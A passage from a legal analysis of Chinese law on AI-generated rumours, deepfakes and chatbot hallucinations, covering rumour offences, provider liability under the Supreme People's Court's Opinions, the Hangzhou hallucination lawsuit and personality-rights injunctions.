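Article 1026 lists six factors for deciding whether the site checked enough: the credibility of the source, whether the site properly investigated content that was obviously likely to cause controversy, how urgent the story was, its connection with public order and good morals, how likely it was to damage the person's reputation, and the site's ability to check it and the cost of doing so.

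Most of these count against the site. It did not know who had sent the clip, and the accusation could ruin the factory's owner. A two-person newsroom might not be able to afford forensic video analysis, but it could have called the factory. The site would have a better case if the clip had come from the city government's verified account and warned residents not to drink the water, because the source would have been credible and a delay could have made people ill.

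The same test should apply to a journalist who asks a chatbot about the factory owner and reports a conviction that the model made up. It is debatable whether a chatbot is "someone else" under Article 1025. If it is, the journalist had a duty to verify its answer, and the chatbot is a poor source because models are known to invent facts. Otherwise, the journalist has published an invented fact and cannot blame an outside source for it.

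Even if the site checked carefully and owes no damages, the factory owner can ask it for a correction. Under Article 1028, anyone who can prove that a media report is inaccurate and violates their reputation can require the outlet to correct or delete it promptly. The article does not mention fault. It refers to media such as newspapers and online outlets, so it is less clear whether the owner could use it against a private individual with a large following.

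### Stories that alarm the public

A false report that a dam has burst may cause thousands of people to flee without damaging anyone's reputation. In that case, nobody can sue for defamation, so it is up to the police and prosecutors to respond.

The lighter penalties come from the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers misconduct short of crime. The police impose these penalties without a trial. A revision of the law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine for spreading rumours from 500 to 1,000 yuan and specified that the person must have spread them deliberately.

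| Provision | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Public Security Administration Punishments Law, Article 29 | Deliberately disrupting public order by spreading rumours or falsely reporting a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency | 5 to 10 days' detention and possibly a fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in minor cases, up to 5 days or a fine |
| The same law, Article 50 | Inventing facts to defame someone | Up to 5 days' detention or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in more serious cases, 5 to 10 days and possibly a fine |
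| Criminal Law, Article 291-1 | Inventing a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency and spreading it online or in the media, or knowingly spreading such a story, with serious disruption of social order | Up to 3 years in prison; 3 to 7 years if the consequences are serious |
| Criminal Law, Article 293 | "Picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which the 2013 interpretation extends to false information online that causes serious public disorder | Usually up to 5 years in prison |

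Article 291-1 covers only false information about dangers, epidemics, disasters and police emergencies. A false story that the government is about to cut pensions would fall outside it, even if the story caused queues at every bank in a city. Prosecutors would have to turn to the much vaguer Article 293 or leave the matter to the police as an administrative offence.

#### Police cases involving AI

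In April 2023 police in Pingliang, Gansu province, found an article claiming that a train had killed nine road workers that morning. More than 20 accounts had posted versions of it, each set in a different place, and the posts had over 15,000 views. The police traced them to a man surnamed Hong, who wanted advertising income and had used ChatGPT to rewrite old news stories so that the platform would not detect them as copies. The police took criminal measures against him on suspicion of picking quarrels, the broader of the two offences.

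A 2024 case in Nanchang involved far more articles. Police there investigated a false report of an explosion in Xi'an and found a man surnamed Wang who ran five companies with 842 accounts. His software produced 4,000 to 7,000 articles a day at its peak. He received administrative detention, a light penalty for an operation of that size. The penalty depends on how much disruption a false story causes, and most of Wang's articles probably caused none because hardly anyone read them.

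After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, a picture of a small boy trapped under rubble spread widely online. Someone had generated it with AI the previous November. Police in Qinghai province put a user in administrative detention for presenting the picture as a scene from the disaster. Generating the picture did not itself break any rule on rumours.

All three cases predate the revised law. Wang and the user in Qinghai would now risk a higher fine, but the possible length of detention has not changed. Hong and Wang made up their stories for money, so the requirement that the conduct be deliberate would not have helped them. It could help people who shared the earthquake picture because they believed it was real.

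### Fake newsreaders and officials

A false warning is more convincing when it seems to come from someone whose job is to give warnings. If a student generated a video of a county's television newsreader announcing a leak at a chemical plant, schools could close and drivers could block the road out of town.

The police can pursue the student for inventing a danger. The newsreader can sue over the copied face and voice, and also for damage to their reputation if viewers believe the newsreader carelessly caused the panic. Under Article 187 of the Code, punishment does not cancel civil liability, so the student could serve ten days in detention and still owe the newsreader an apology and compensation. If the student can't afford both a fine and the compensation, the compensation comes first.

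The police case can help the newsreader, who may not know who made the video. Police can obtain account records that a private claimant would struggle to get, and if the penalty decision names the student, the newsreader will know whom to sue.

The television station could sue if the video used its name or damaged its reputation. The chemical company could also rely on the words "someone else" in Article 4, because the student used an identifiable newsreader to spread a falsehood about its plant.

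An official whose likeness appears in such a video has the same personality rights as the newsreader. If the maker used a fake mayor to collect "registration fees" for an invented subsidy, prosecutors could also consider charges of fraud or the separate offence of impersonating a state official to deceive people.

If the newsreader is invented and resembles no real person, nobody has a claim over the use of their face or voice, but the penalty for the false alarm is the same. Omitting the required AI label would breach the labelling rules whether the newsreader is real or invented.

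### Rumours that turn out to be true

The most serious objection to rumour offences is that the authorities can use them against people who are right, or nearly right. The best-known example is Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan who told a group of fellow doctors online on 30 December 2019 that seven people from a local market had SARS. Four days later, police made him sign a reprimand for making untrue statements. The disease was COVID-19, which is caused by a new virus related to the SARS virus, and Li died of it in February 2020.

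The vagueness of Article 293, which covers picking quarrels, adds to the concern. Chinese lawyers call the offence a "pocket crime" because so many kinds of conduct fit into it. In 2022, Zhu Zhengfu, a lawyer and member of the national political advisory body, proposed abolishing it. The law does not define a rumour either. In ordinary Chinese, the word can mean an unconfirmed report as well as a false one, and during an emergency almost everything people know is unconfirmed.

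Within weeks of the Wuhan case, an article on the Supreme People's Court's WeChat account in January 2020 argued that the doctors' information was not completely fabricated, and that the public might have been better off believing it and wearing masks. It called for tolerance of information that is basically true, spread without malice and not seriously harmful. After a national investigation, the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand in March 2020 and apologised to Li's family.

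Under the 2023 guidance on online abuse, people who report crimes or misconduct online similarly do not commit defamation unless they invent the facts or knowingly spread invented ones. The guidance also does not treat criticism as an insult merely because it is one-sided or strongly worded. The revised public-security law likewise punishes people for spreading rumours only if they do so deliberately.

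These standards are sensible, but they offer limited protection because the police apply them first. Someone detained for five days can ask for a review or sue the police, but may have served the five days before a court hears the case. The Opinions do not help, because they guide courts in AI disputes rather than police decisions about whether to act against a post.

People can also use false AI-generated pictures to illustrate true news. Suppose a river floods a town and local officials deny that anyone has died. A resident who knows of three deaths but took no photographs posts about them with an AI-generated picture of a flooded street. The police could cite the picture as proof that the resident was deliberately spreading a rumour. Under the test in the Court's 2020 article, they should take no action against the resident, because the report of the deaths is true and the picture misleads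 nobody about whether the town flooded.

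## Who is liable: the user, the AI service and the platform

Someone who finds a fake of themselves often cannot trace its maker, or learns that the maker has no money. The company whose model generated the fake and the platform that carried it are easier to find and more likely to be able to pay. Whether they have to pay depends on Articles 3 and 7 of the Opinions, read together with the Civil Code.

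### Fault under Article 3

Under Article 3, a defendant is liable only if they were at fault, unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. Zhao explains that the claimant normally has to prove fault, but for some wrongs the law presumes it and the defendant has to disprove it, and for a few others fault is irrelevant. According to Zhao, the Court made fault the general rule because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

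The Supreme People's Court's text tells judges to consider the following when they assess fault:

- the setting in which someone used the AI, and how autonomously it worked
- how transparent the technology and the information about it were
- the potential risks and how far they could reach
- what developers, providers and others did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm

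These factors favour the provider of a general-purpose chatbot over the maker of an app built to undress people in photographs. The provider cannot easily predict which of millions of answers will hurt someone, while the app's maker knows how nearly every customer will use it. Article 2 supports this distinction by directing courts to consider how risks and the ability to control them differ between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones.

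Fault matters mainly for compensation. Cheng Xiao (2026) points out in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* that Article 995 of the Code lets a person demand an end to a violation without proving fault or damage. A company that did nothing wrong may therefore still have to stop its model from generating someone's face.

As an exception to the general rule, Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires an organisation that harms someone by processing their personal information to prove that it was not at fault. A company that extracted a faceprint without separate consent would therefore find a data claim harder to defend against than a portrait claim.

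### When the model invents the content

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot about an accountant who has applied for a job, and it answers that the accountant served two years in prison for embezzlement. The accountant has never been in court. The manager asked in good faith, and the false answer is an AI hallucination that nobody intended.

Under the first part of Article 7, if AI-generated content violates someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, that person can notify the service provider. A provider that then fails to take necessary measures in time, such as stopping the model from generating the content, is liable for the harm. The list of rights is open-ended, so the rule should also cover a model that produces a real actress's face when a user asks only for a journalist.

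Before the notice, Article 7 gives the accountant no claim for compensation against the provider. The manager is probably not liable either, unless they repeated the story carelessly. If the accountant lost the job on the day of the first answer, they may have nobody to claim compensation from.

After the notice, the provider alone is liable, because no user did anything wrong. The text refers to "the harm caused", whereas Article 1195 of the Code limits a platform's liability to the additional harm that follows its failure to act. A claimant could therefore argue that a provider who ignores a notice must pay for all the harm since the first false answer. The narrower reading is better, because ignoring a notice cannot have caused earlier harm.

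People often discover a hallucination by asking a chatbot about themselves. Cheng Xiao argues that the answer does not normally damage their reputation, because only they have seen it. He makes an exception where others have probably seen it too, as with a prominent public figure. Even so, the accountant could use a screenshot of the answer to notify the provider before the next employer asks the chatbot.

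### When a user asks for the fake

Under the second part of Article 7, a user who "maliciously induces" a model to generate infringing content, for example with infringing prompts, is liable even if the claimant has not notified them. The provider becomes liable if, after notice, it fails to stop generating the content, block the relevant prompts or take other necessary measures in time. The claimant can then pursue both under Article 1195.

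The Beijing Internet Court reasoned similarly about Sun's sexualised drawings of Cheng. According to the judgment that Cheng Xiao quotes, the software was a tool, and Sun had decided to generate and post the pictures.

Xinhua translates the condition as "deliberately", but the Chinese word, 恶意, means "maliciously". That describes a user who repeatedly rephrases a request to get past a filter better than a teenager who puts a teacher's face in a funny video to amuse the class. The teenager can still be liable under Article 4 and the Code, neither of which requires malice. If the teacher notifies the provider and it does nothing, the teacher would probably have a claim against it too, because it would be strange to protect a provider that ignored a complaint just because the user meant no harm.

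### What the notice must contain

A notice must include initial evidence of the infringement and the claimant's real identity. Xu Wei (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, suggests using chat records and screenshots to show the provider what its model generated. This helps because an answer in a private chat has no public web address. Including the date and, if known, the prompt would also help.

Xu would also accept notices from people other than the person affected, but Article 7 refers to notice by the rights holder, so a friend's complaint may not be enough. Such a complaint would still make it harder for the provider to claim later that it knew nothing.

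The identity requirement discourages false complaints, and Article 1195 makes anyone who sends a wrongful notice liable for the loss it causes. But the requirement places a heavy burden on some victims. A woman who finds a sexual fake of herself has to give her real name to the company behind the undressing app, and she may deeply distrust that company.

### Which measures are enough

The text names two measures: stopping the infringing output and blocking the prompts that lead to it. It sets no deadline and allows other measures. According to the Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), the standard courts will use to decide which measures are necessary is still unclear and will probably emerge from individual cases.

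Xu accepts that measures for AI services are mostly preventive, because an AI service has to stop its model from producing the same content again, whereas a video platform deletes a file. These measures can include warning users or restricting the accounts of users who keep prompting the model for harmful content.

Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, goes further for copyright and counts changing the model's parameters as a possible necessary measure where a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content. This approach also suits a chatbot that reports the same false conviction every time someone enters the accountant's name. It works much less well for a falsehood that appeared once in a thousand answers, because the provider could retrain the model and still not know whether it had solved the problem.

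Blocking prompts can also harm other people. If the accountant has a common name such as Wang Wei, blocking every question that contains it would affect thousands of others. A provider could instead block answers that combine the name with the accountant's employer and the invented crime.

### How the rules differ from those for platforms

Articles 1195 to 1197 of the Code predate generative AI services and deal with users who infringe rights through an online service. People's Court Daily describes the notice rule in Article 1195 as a "safe harbour" that courts can apply to AI services by reference.

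| | Platform hosting a user's post | AI service under Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the notice | Initial evidence and real identity | The same |
| Action required | Forward the notice to the user and take measures such as deleting or blocking the post | Stop generating the content and, where a user induced it, block the prompts |
| Who shares liability | The user who posted it | The user who maliciously prompted it; nobody if the model invented it |
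| User's right to object | Article 1196 lets the user send a statement with initial evidence that the post is lawful | Not mentioned |
| Liability without notice | Article 1197, if the platform knew or should have known | Not mentioned |

Before the Court released the Opinions, Cheng Xiao argued that the notice rule should not protect AI providers. Unlike a platform, which transmits what its users made, an AI company chooses the training data, algorithms and model, and so helps to create the output. He therefore treats the output as the provider's own act. A negligent provider would be liable from the first answer, although the user's conduct and the limits of current technology could reduce or exclude its liability.

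This description is convincing for a hallucination. The manager only asked a question and the accountant wasn't involved, so the false conviction can only have come from the provider's system. It is less convincing for a face swap, because the user supplies the photograph and decides what to do with the result.

The drafters disagreed with Cheng Xiao. According to People's Court Daily, they considered infringement through generative AI highly similar to traditional online infringement in the parties, values and circumstances involved. But if a court accepted Cheng's approach, the accountant could argue that the provider was careless before it received any notice. Cheng would ask a chatbot that searches the web to provide genuine links to its sources, and he would find the provider negligent if the chatbot cited a court report that does not exist.

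### Liability without notice

Under Article 1197, a platform that knows or should know that a user is infringing someone's rights, and fails to act, is jointly liable with that user even if nobody complained. Article 7 refers to Article 1195 but not Article 1197. In the heading of Article 7, the Court also tells judges to be cautious in holding generative AI providers liable. A provider could argue that the Court meant to require notice for liability in every case.

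That argument should fail because the Opinions cannot repeal part of the Civil Code, and Article 3 requires judges to consider what a provider did to prevent infringement. Prevention would hardly matter if no provider could be at fault until someone complained. Xu reads the notice rule as a ground for liability, not an exemption from it, which implies that a claimant who sent no notice can still rely on another ground.

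Courts have already rejected the safe-harbour defence in copyright cases. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a case against a Hangzhou platform where users could create and share models that generated recognisable pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court accepted that the platform had not made or distributed the pictures itself, but held it liable for contributing to the infringement because it had not taken reasonable care. An appeal court upheld the ruling. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court also ruled against a service that drew Ultraman when users entered the name, according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

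The Opinions cover copyright in a separate article, so these cases do not settle liability for deepfakes and cloned voices, but the principle is much the same. Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court told China Youth Daily that liability for copyright infringement should match a party's control and duty of care, and that profit and each party's part in generating the content also matter. The ruling on the "AI companion" app reached a comparable result for personality rights because the company had designed the app to encourage what its users did.

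A provider should not be at fault merely because it knows that models hallucinate, or every chatbot company would be liable for every false answer. Cheng Xiao gives better examples of fault without notice: a provider builds a tool mainly for defaming people, ignores a known defect that makes its model produce defamatory answers, or lets a user continue when it knows or should know what that user is doing. In the last example, he would hold the provider and the user jointly and severally liable, so the claimant could demand the whole sum from either.

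### The first lawsuit over a hallucination

In what Chinese media describe as the country's first case over an AI hallucination, the claimant, Liang, asked a chatbot on 29 June 2025 about applying to a college, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of the college's campuses. Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, report that after he corrected the chatbot, it generated further answers stating that the campus existed and offering 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. It generated an admission of the mistake only after he supplied the college's own admissions information, followed by a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

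He did so on 25 July, according to the newspaper report *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026), which describes the college as a vocational one in Yunnan. He claimed 9,999 yuan from the company that ran the chatbot. Most reports appeared in 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025.

Liang lost. The court held that the offer of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used it to express an intention to pay. A user also had no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

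The court decided that the chatbot was a service, so the no-fault rules for defective products did not apply. It reasoned that the chatbot had no single specific use or workable quality standard, and that its answers were not usually highly dangerous. It also reasoned that the company could not sufficiently foresee or control those answers, and that no-fault liability might hold back the industry. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* says the ruling sets a precedent, but other courts do not have to follow it.

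#### The duty of care

The court divided a provider's duty of care into three parts:

| Duty | What the provider must do | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Strictly review for toxic, harmful and illegal information | The disputed answer was merely inaccurate |
| Warnings | Tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings where major interests are at stake | The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
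| Reliability | Use the technical measures common in the industry | The company used methods such as retrieving source material before answering |

The company was therefore not at fault. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed an application or incurred extra costs, and the court found that the answer had not materially affected his decision. Neither side appealed. CTILS notes that the court would expect more from services in fields such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship.

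The ruling is less discouraging for the accountant than it looks. Liang claimed only financial loss, so the court needed to find a breach of duty before it could call the company's conduct wrongful. The accountant can point to a violation of their reputation, which the law protects directly. They would still have to prove fault to obtain compensation, and a company with good warnings and ordinary safeguards would have a strong defence until it received a notice. After that, a warning that answers may be wrong would help the company much less, because it was meant for the manager who asked the question and does not remove the false conviction.

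The duty to review illegal content could matter more for deepfakes. In a comment printed with Song and Wu's report, Cheng Xiao calls it a duty of result, meaning that a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates such content. Obscene images are illegal in China whoever appears in them, so on this reasoning the maker of an undressing app could be at fault even if no one had notified it. But illegal content cannot include every falsehood about a person, because Article 7's notice rule would then cover almost nothing.

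People's Court Daily contrasts Liang's case with one in which a court held a provider liable after its model invented criminal charges. The second case appears to be the Nanjing dispute over a defamatory hallucination, and is closer to the accountant's situation.

### Why providers need not screen everything

Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court explained the notice rule at the press conference. According to 央视新闻, he said that output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt. He reasoned that the law cannot require a provider to predict, review and intercept every infringement, because the provider cannot know in advance what each user will type and the volume of output is enormous. Once the provider receives a notice, he said, it can and should act.

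This is a good argument against checking every answer for truth. No filter could have established that the accountant had never been to prison. The argument is weaker for a sexual image of a real person, because a provider does not need to know who is in an uploaded photograph to refuse to undress them.

The notice rule also depends on victims finding the fake, which they often cannot do. The accountant will not see the manager's chat, and may hear only that someone else got the job. Even a victim who finds a fake may have nowhere to report it, since People's Court Daily lists missing complaint channels among the difficulties claimants face. Because a model can give a different answer each time, a similar output may appear the next day even after one is stopped.

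Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, argue that one safe-harbour rule cannot work for all AI output because the risks vary so much. They would treat content that only slightly alters a user's input as especially risky, and would require providers to warn of the risk and block the content promptly. A face swap based on an uploaded photograph seems to fit this category. The proposal would most help the victims least likely to find the fake themselves.

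To address regeneration, Xu would require a provider, after notice, to prevent the harmful content from appearing again. This duty would be limited in time, and its scope would depend on the business model and the state of the technology. This is a sensible reading of "stop generating", since suppressing one answer achieves little if the provider allows the same accusation in slightly different words. But the duty does not help a victim who never learns of the first answer. That victim can get compensation from the provider only if the provider is liable without notice.

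### One fake and four defendants

Suppose a frying-pan seller hires a freelancer to make a video advertisement. The freelancer uploads clips of a television chef to a face- and voice-cloning app and types a script in which she praises the pans. The seller posts the video on a short-video platform on 1 March. The chef sees it on 10 March and notifies the app maker and the platform the next day, with screenshots, a link and proof of her identity.

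The platform removes the video on 12 March, but the app maker does nothing. On 20 March the freelancer uses the app to make a second advertisement with her face and voice, and the seller puts it on its own website.

| Defendant | First video | Second video |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | Liable from the start | Liable from the start |
| Seller | Liable from the start | Liable from the start |
| App maker | Not liable unless it knew or should have known | Liable with the freelancer for ignoring the notice |
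| Video platform | Not liable unless it knew or should have known before the notice | Not involved |

The seller cannot escape liability by blaming the freelancer, just as the bookseller in Li's case could not escape it by blaming its livestreamer. If the freelancer had shown the seller a convincing forged licence, the seller might avoid paying compensation, as the good-faith buyer did in Yin's case, but the seller would still have to remove the video.

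The app maker should not be excused for doing nothing for nine days, even if the chef's notice identified only a finished video and not the account or prompt behind it. It could have searched its records for the video or asked her for more information. To block her face in future uploads, it might need to store her faceprint, which requires her separate consent. She could consent in the notice, but she may not want to give her biometric data to the company that helped to copy her.

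The app maker would be in a worse position on the first video if it had never prompted users to obtain consent, which the Deep Synthesis Provisions require it to do. Cheng Xiao would treat breaching a legal duty meant to prevent harmful output as negligence in itself. Under a similar approach, the chef could claim compensation from the app maker for the first video without relying on her notice.

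The platform did what Article 1195 requires by acting within a day. If its staff had approved the video for a paid promotion and recognised the chef, she could argue under Article 1197 that they should have asked about consent before 1 March. The platform in the actress's case was liable for failing to review a drama series, but a court might expect less checking of an ordinary upload.

The result changes if the freelancer typed only "friendly middle-aged chef" and the model produced the chef's face by itself. The freelancer and the seller might not be at fault until they learned of the resemblance, and the app maker could rely on the first part of Article 7. The chef might get no compensation for the first ten days, though she could still demand that all of them stop using her face.

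## Court orders that stop a fake quickly

The television chef whose cloned face is used to sell frying pans can demand that everyone involved stop, but she may wait months for a judgment. Chinese courts normally have six months to decide an ordinary civil case at first instance, and an appeal takes longer still. By then, most of the advertisement's audience will have seen it.

Article 8 of the Opinions covers the personality-rights injunction, which lets a court order someone to stop a violation without first holding a full trial. China Youth Daily explains that violations using AI are cheap to commit, spread quickly and are hard to reverse, so a lawsuit afterwards often comes too late to protect the victim.

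Article 997 of the Civil Code has allowed courts to issue these orders since 2021, as Shen Weixing pointed out to 央视新闻. MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025) reports that in September 2025 He Xiaorong, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, said the Court would step up their use against online abuse and false accusations. The Opinions create no new law, so Article 997 still sets the conditions for an order.

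### What an applicant must show

Article 997 requires evidence of two things:

- someone is unlawfully violating the applicant's personality rights, or is about to
- unless the court stops this promptly, the applicant will suffer damage that is hard to repair

If someone posted a fake in March, deleted it in April and shows no sign of posting it again, a court has nothing left to stop, though the person in it can still sue for compensation. A threat to share a fake can be enough for an urgent order. A man who writes to his former partner, "Pay me by Friday or your colleagues get the video", has made the violation imminent. Someone who only hears that a fake of them exists on a classmate's laptop has a weaker case, because nothing suggests the classmate will send it to anyone.

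The second condition is easier for some victims to meet than for others. If a company uses a singer's synthetic voice to advertise noodles, the singer loses a licence fee, which a court can estimate and award later. Money is a much weaker remedy when pupils have seen a sexual fake of their teacher. A commercial fake could still qualify if the damage went beyond the fee, for example if a deepfake showed a doctor telling patients to stop taking their insulin.

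As with other demands to end a violation, an applicant under Article 997 does not have to show fault, because the article refers to an unlawful act. A court can therefore order someone to take down a fake even if they believed it was real when they shared it.

#### Who may apply

The Code's wording covers organisations as well as individuals, so a hospital could apply for an order if a deepfake of its head surgeon damaged the hospital's own reputation. A parent can apply on behalf of a young child.

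It is less clear whether a dead person's relatives can get an injunction. Article 994 lets them sue, but Article 997 injunctions protect the applicant's own personality rights. A judge could extend Article 997 to relatives by analogy. A widow who wants to stop a concert next week that uses AI to imitate her husband would be safer if she also applied for preservation, the preliminary measure in the Civil Procedure Law.

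#### How strong the evidence must be

Article 997 does not set a standard of proof. At trial, a Chinese court normally accepts a disputed fact only if it is highly probable. If the court applied that standard before issuing an injunction, the victim might have to wait weeks for a forensic report while the video spread.

Domestic violence law is a better model. Under a judicial interpretation that took effect in August 2022, a court can issue a protection order if it finds that violence, or a real danger of it, is "relatively likely". This standard is easier to meet because victims need protection before the court can investigate fully. The interpretation does not cover deepfakes, but victims of deepfakes have the same need.

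People's Court Daily presents Article 8 as a response to the difficulties victims face, including getting proof and the cost of suing. An injunction mainly helps by reducing delay. Victims still have to collect evidence and persuade a judge, and many will need a lawyer.

### From the first screenshot to the order

Si Yanli's example of a sexual rumour spread by face swap also illustrated Article 8. The case of a pharmacist in a small city shows how such an application might work.

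On Monday evening a friend sends the pharmacist a link to a 40-second sex video with her face on another woman's body. The caption names her pharmacy and claims she sleeps with customers. Before contacting anyone, she makes a screen recording that shows the link, the account name, the date and the number of views, so that she will still have proof the video existed if the poster deletes it. She also finds the holiday photo the maker seems to have used, and photographs a scar on her shoulder that the woman in the video does not have.

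On Tuesday she notifies the platform and reports the video to the police. Views have risen from 600 to 9,000, and two customers have mentioned the video to her. The account has promised a second video for Friday. She records all this because the spread and the reactions help show damage that is hard to repair, and the promise shows that another violation is imminent.

The video is still online on Wednesday, so she applies to a court. Under Chinese procedural rules, the victim's home counts as a place where the harm from online infringement occurs, so she should be able to apply locally even if the platform is in Beijing. Her application should identify each link and the exact measures she wants. A mark in the corner of the video shows which AI service produced it, so she names that company too.

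She does not need to prove how much money she has lost, or obtain a confession from the maker. The judge needs enough evidence to believe that the face is hers, that the video is fake, and that waiting would make things considerably worse. According to Xinhua, Si said that the court can order the user to stop and can also order the platform and the AI service to take necessary measures promptly. Here, it might order:

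- the user to delete the video and not publish the second one
- the platform to remove the links she listed, along with exact copies
- the AI service to stop that account from generating sexual content with her face

### Ordering a platform or an AI service to act

Article 997 lets a court order "the actor" to stop. That term clearly covers the person who posted the pharmacist's video, but less clearly a platform that only stored it. Si explains that courts can also order platforms and AI services to act, which is very useful to victims because the poster may ignore an order or be impossible to find.

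A platform might object that the Opinions cannot extend Article 997 to people it does not already cover. The objection is weak if the platform left the video online after receiving a proper notice, because its failure to act then contributes to the violation. The objection is stronger if the platform first learns of the video from the court. Even then, the platform would gain little by resisting, because it would now know about the video and would risk liability by leaving it online.

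Shen told CCTV News (央视新闻) that the measures should vary with the circumstances and must not exceed what is necessary, which leaves platforms some room to operate. In the pharmacist's case, removing the video and exact copies is clearly proportionate. Closing the account might also be proportionate if it exists only to publish sexual fakes. Blocking every post that mentions her pharmacy would be excessive, because it would also hide its opening hours and customers' complaints about its prices.

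The same limit should protect the AI service's other users. A court could require the company to stop one account from putting the pharmacist's face into sexual content, but it would rarely need to shut down the whole video generator. There is less reason to protect an app that does little except undress people in photographs, because blocking its main function would prevent hardly any lawful use.

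### Whether the victim also has to sue

Nothing in Article 997 requires the applicant to file a lawsuit, before or after the order. The Court's official list of case types supports this reading, because since 2021 it has included applications for personality-rights injunctions among the non-litigation procedures, separately from applications for preservation. The pharmacist may only want the video removed, in which case making her sue for compensation would be pointless.

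Someone who has already sued can still ask for an injunction. A case in a collection listed by China Daily supports issuing one against a person who continues the infringement during the lawsuit. Such an injunction is useful because posters sometimes respond to a lawsuit by publishing more.

#### Preservation under the Civil Procedure Law

Preservation is the older way to get an urgent order. Under Article 103 of the Civil Procedure Law, a court hearing a lawsuit can order a party to do something or not to do it. In an emergency, Article 104 lets someone apply before suing, but the applicant must provide security, usually money or a guarantee, to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong.

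In June 2013 a Beijing court issued a preservation order to stop an auction house from exhibiting or publishing private letters by the late writer Qian Zhongshu, his wife Yang Jiang and their daughter. Yang had applied for the order before suing. Her main concern was the family's privacy, but the order was based on copyright in the letters. The pharmacist could use copyright in this way only if she owned the copyright in the holiday photograph, but Article 997 lets her rely directly on her rights to her portrait and reputation.

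| | Notice to the platform or AI service | Personality-rights injunction | Preservation before a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | A court | A court |
| Can it stop a first posting? | Not normally | Yes, if the posting is imminent | Yes, in an emergency |
| Time limit for the decision | The company must act "in time" | None in Article 997 | 48 hours |
| Security | None | None required by Article 997 | Required |
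| Later lawsuit | Not needed | Not required by Article 997 | Within 30 days, or the court lifts the order |
| If someone ignores it | The company risks liability for the harm | The court can punish disobedience | The court can punish disobedience |

A notice to the platform is usually the best first step because it is free and a cooperative platform may act within hours. The victim can apply to a court without waiting for an answer. If a former partner threatens to send a sexual fake by private message, there is no post for a platform to remove, so an injunction is much more useful.

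Preservation's clear advantage is that the court has to decide within two days. A victim who can afford the security and intends to sue anyway may prefer it for that reason.

### How long the process and the order last

Article 997 sets no deadline for courts, although speed is the main reason to use it. Courts must decide on a domestic violence protection order within 72 hours, or within 24 in an emergency. The same limits would suit sexual fakes, since a judge can usually compare a face with a photograph in an afternoon. A disputed accusation of bribery may take longer to assess.

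The article does not fix how long an order lasts either. Domestic violence orders last up to six months, and courts can extend them. In intellectual property disputes, preliminary orders normally continue until the final judgment takes effect. That works less well for someone who never sues, because no judgment will replace the order. A fixed period with a right to ask for more time would be fairer to both sides, at least for orders about future conduct. There would be no need to restore a removed sexual deepfake when the period ends.

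#### Disobedience and challenges

Under the Civil Procedure Law, a court can fine an individual who refuses to obey its rulings up to 100,000 yuan, and a company between 50,000 and 1 million yuan. It can also detain the individual, or the manager responsible within the company, for up to 15 days. If the refusal is serious, prosecutors can bring charges under Article 313 of the Criminal Law.

These penalties make an injunction stronger than a notice. If a platform ignores the order, the court can fine it without waiting for the pharmacist to sue.

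Article 997 does not set out how to challenge an order. A person subject to a preservation order can ask the court to reconsider it once, but must obey it in the meantime. The domestic violence rules allow a similar request within five days. Courts could reasonably treat personality-rights injunctions the same way, if they rule quickly on challenges to orders that remove news or criticism.

### Anonymous makers and new copies

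The pharmacist may know only that her harasser uses the name "Night Rain 88". She must be able to identify this person to sue them, but she can seek an urgent order against the platform, whose name and address are public. Chinese platforms must verify users' identities, so the platform will often have a phone number for the account. If she sues the platform and it blames the user, the court can order it to disclose the user's name and contact details. This won't help if the user registered with a stolen identity or posted on a foreign website.

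New copies are harder to stop. A platform can calculate a digital fingerprint of the video and block matching files, but a simple match may fail if another user crops the picture or adds music. An order limited to the original link would do little to stop these copies, while an order to remove anything resembling the pharmacist could also cover her own holiday videos.

A sensible order would cover the listed links, exact copies, and edited versions that still show the same fake scene. The platform could search for the first two itself and rely on the pharmacist to report edited versions it missed. She would still need to name other platforms separately, because an order against one company does not bind its competitors. Nor does it bind a stranger who later makes a different fake, and the AI service's measures against the first account may not stop that person.

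### The risk to lawful speech

An order made before a trial can remove a genuine video by mistake. For example, a former cook at a restaurant chain might post real footage of a manager washing mouldy meat for customers' meals. The manager tells the court that the video is a deepfake, and the chain says it will lose thousands of customers by the weekend. If the judge hears only from them and orders the platform to remove the video, people will keep eating there while the cook tries to prove that it is genuine.

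Removing a video by mistake is much more dangerous in the restaurant's case than in the pharmacist's. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to publish a sexual video with the pharmacist's face on it, so the public would lose little if a court removed it too readily. Removing a genuine video of the restaurant would hide a danger to health. Judges should therefore ask for stronger evidence of fakery when a video accuses someone of wrongdoing, and should hear from the person who posted it unless there is no time.

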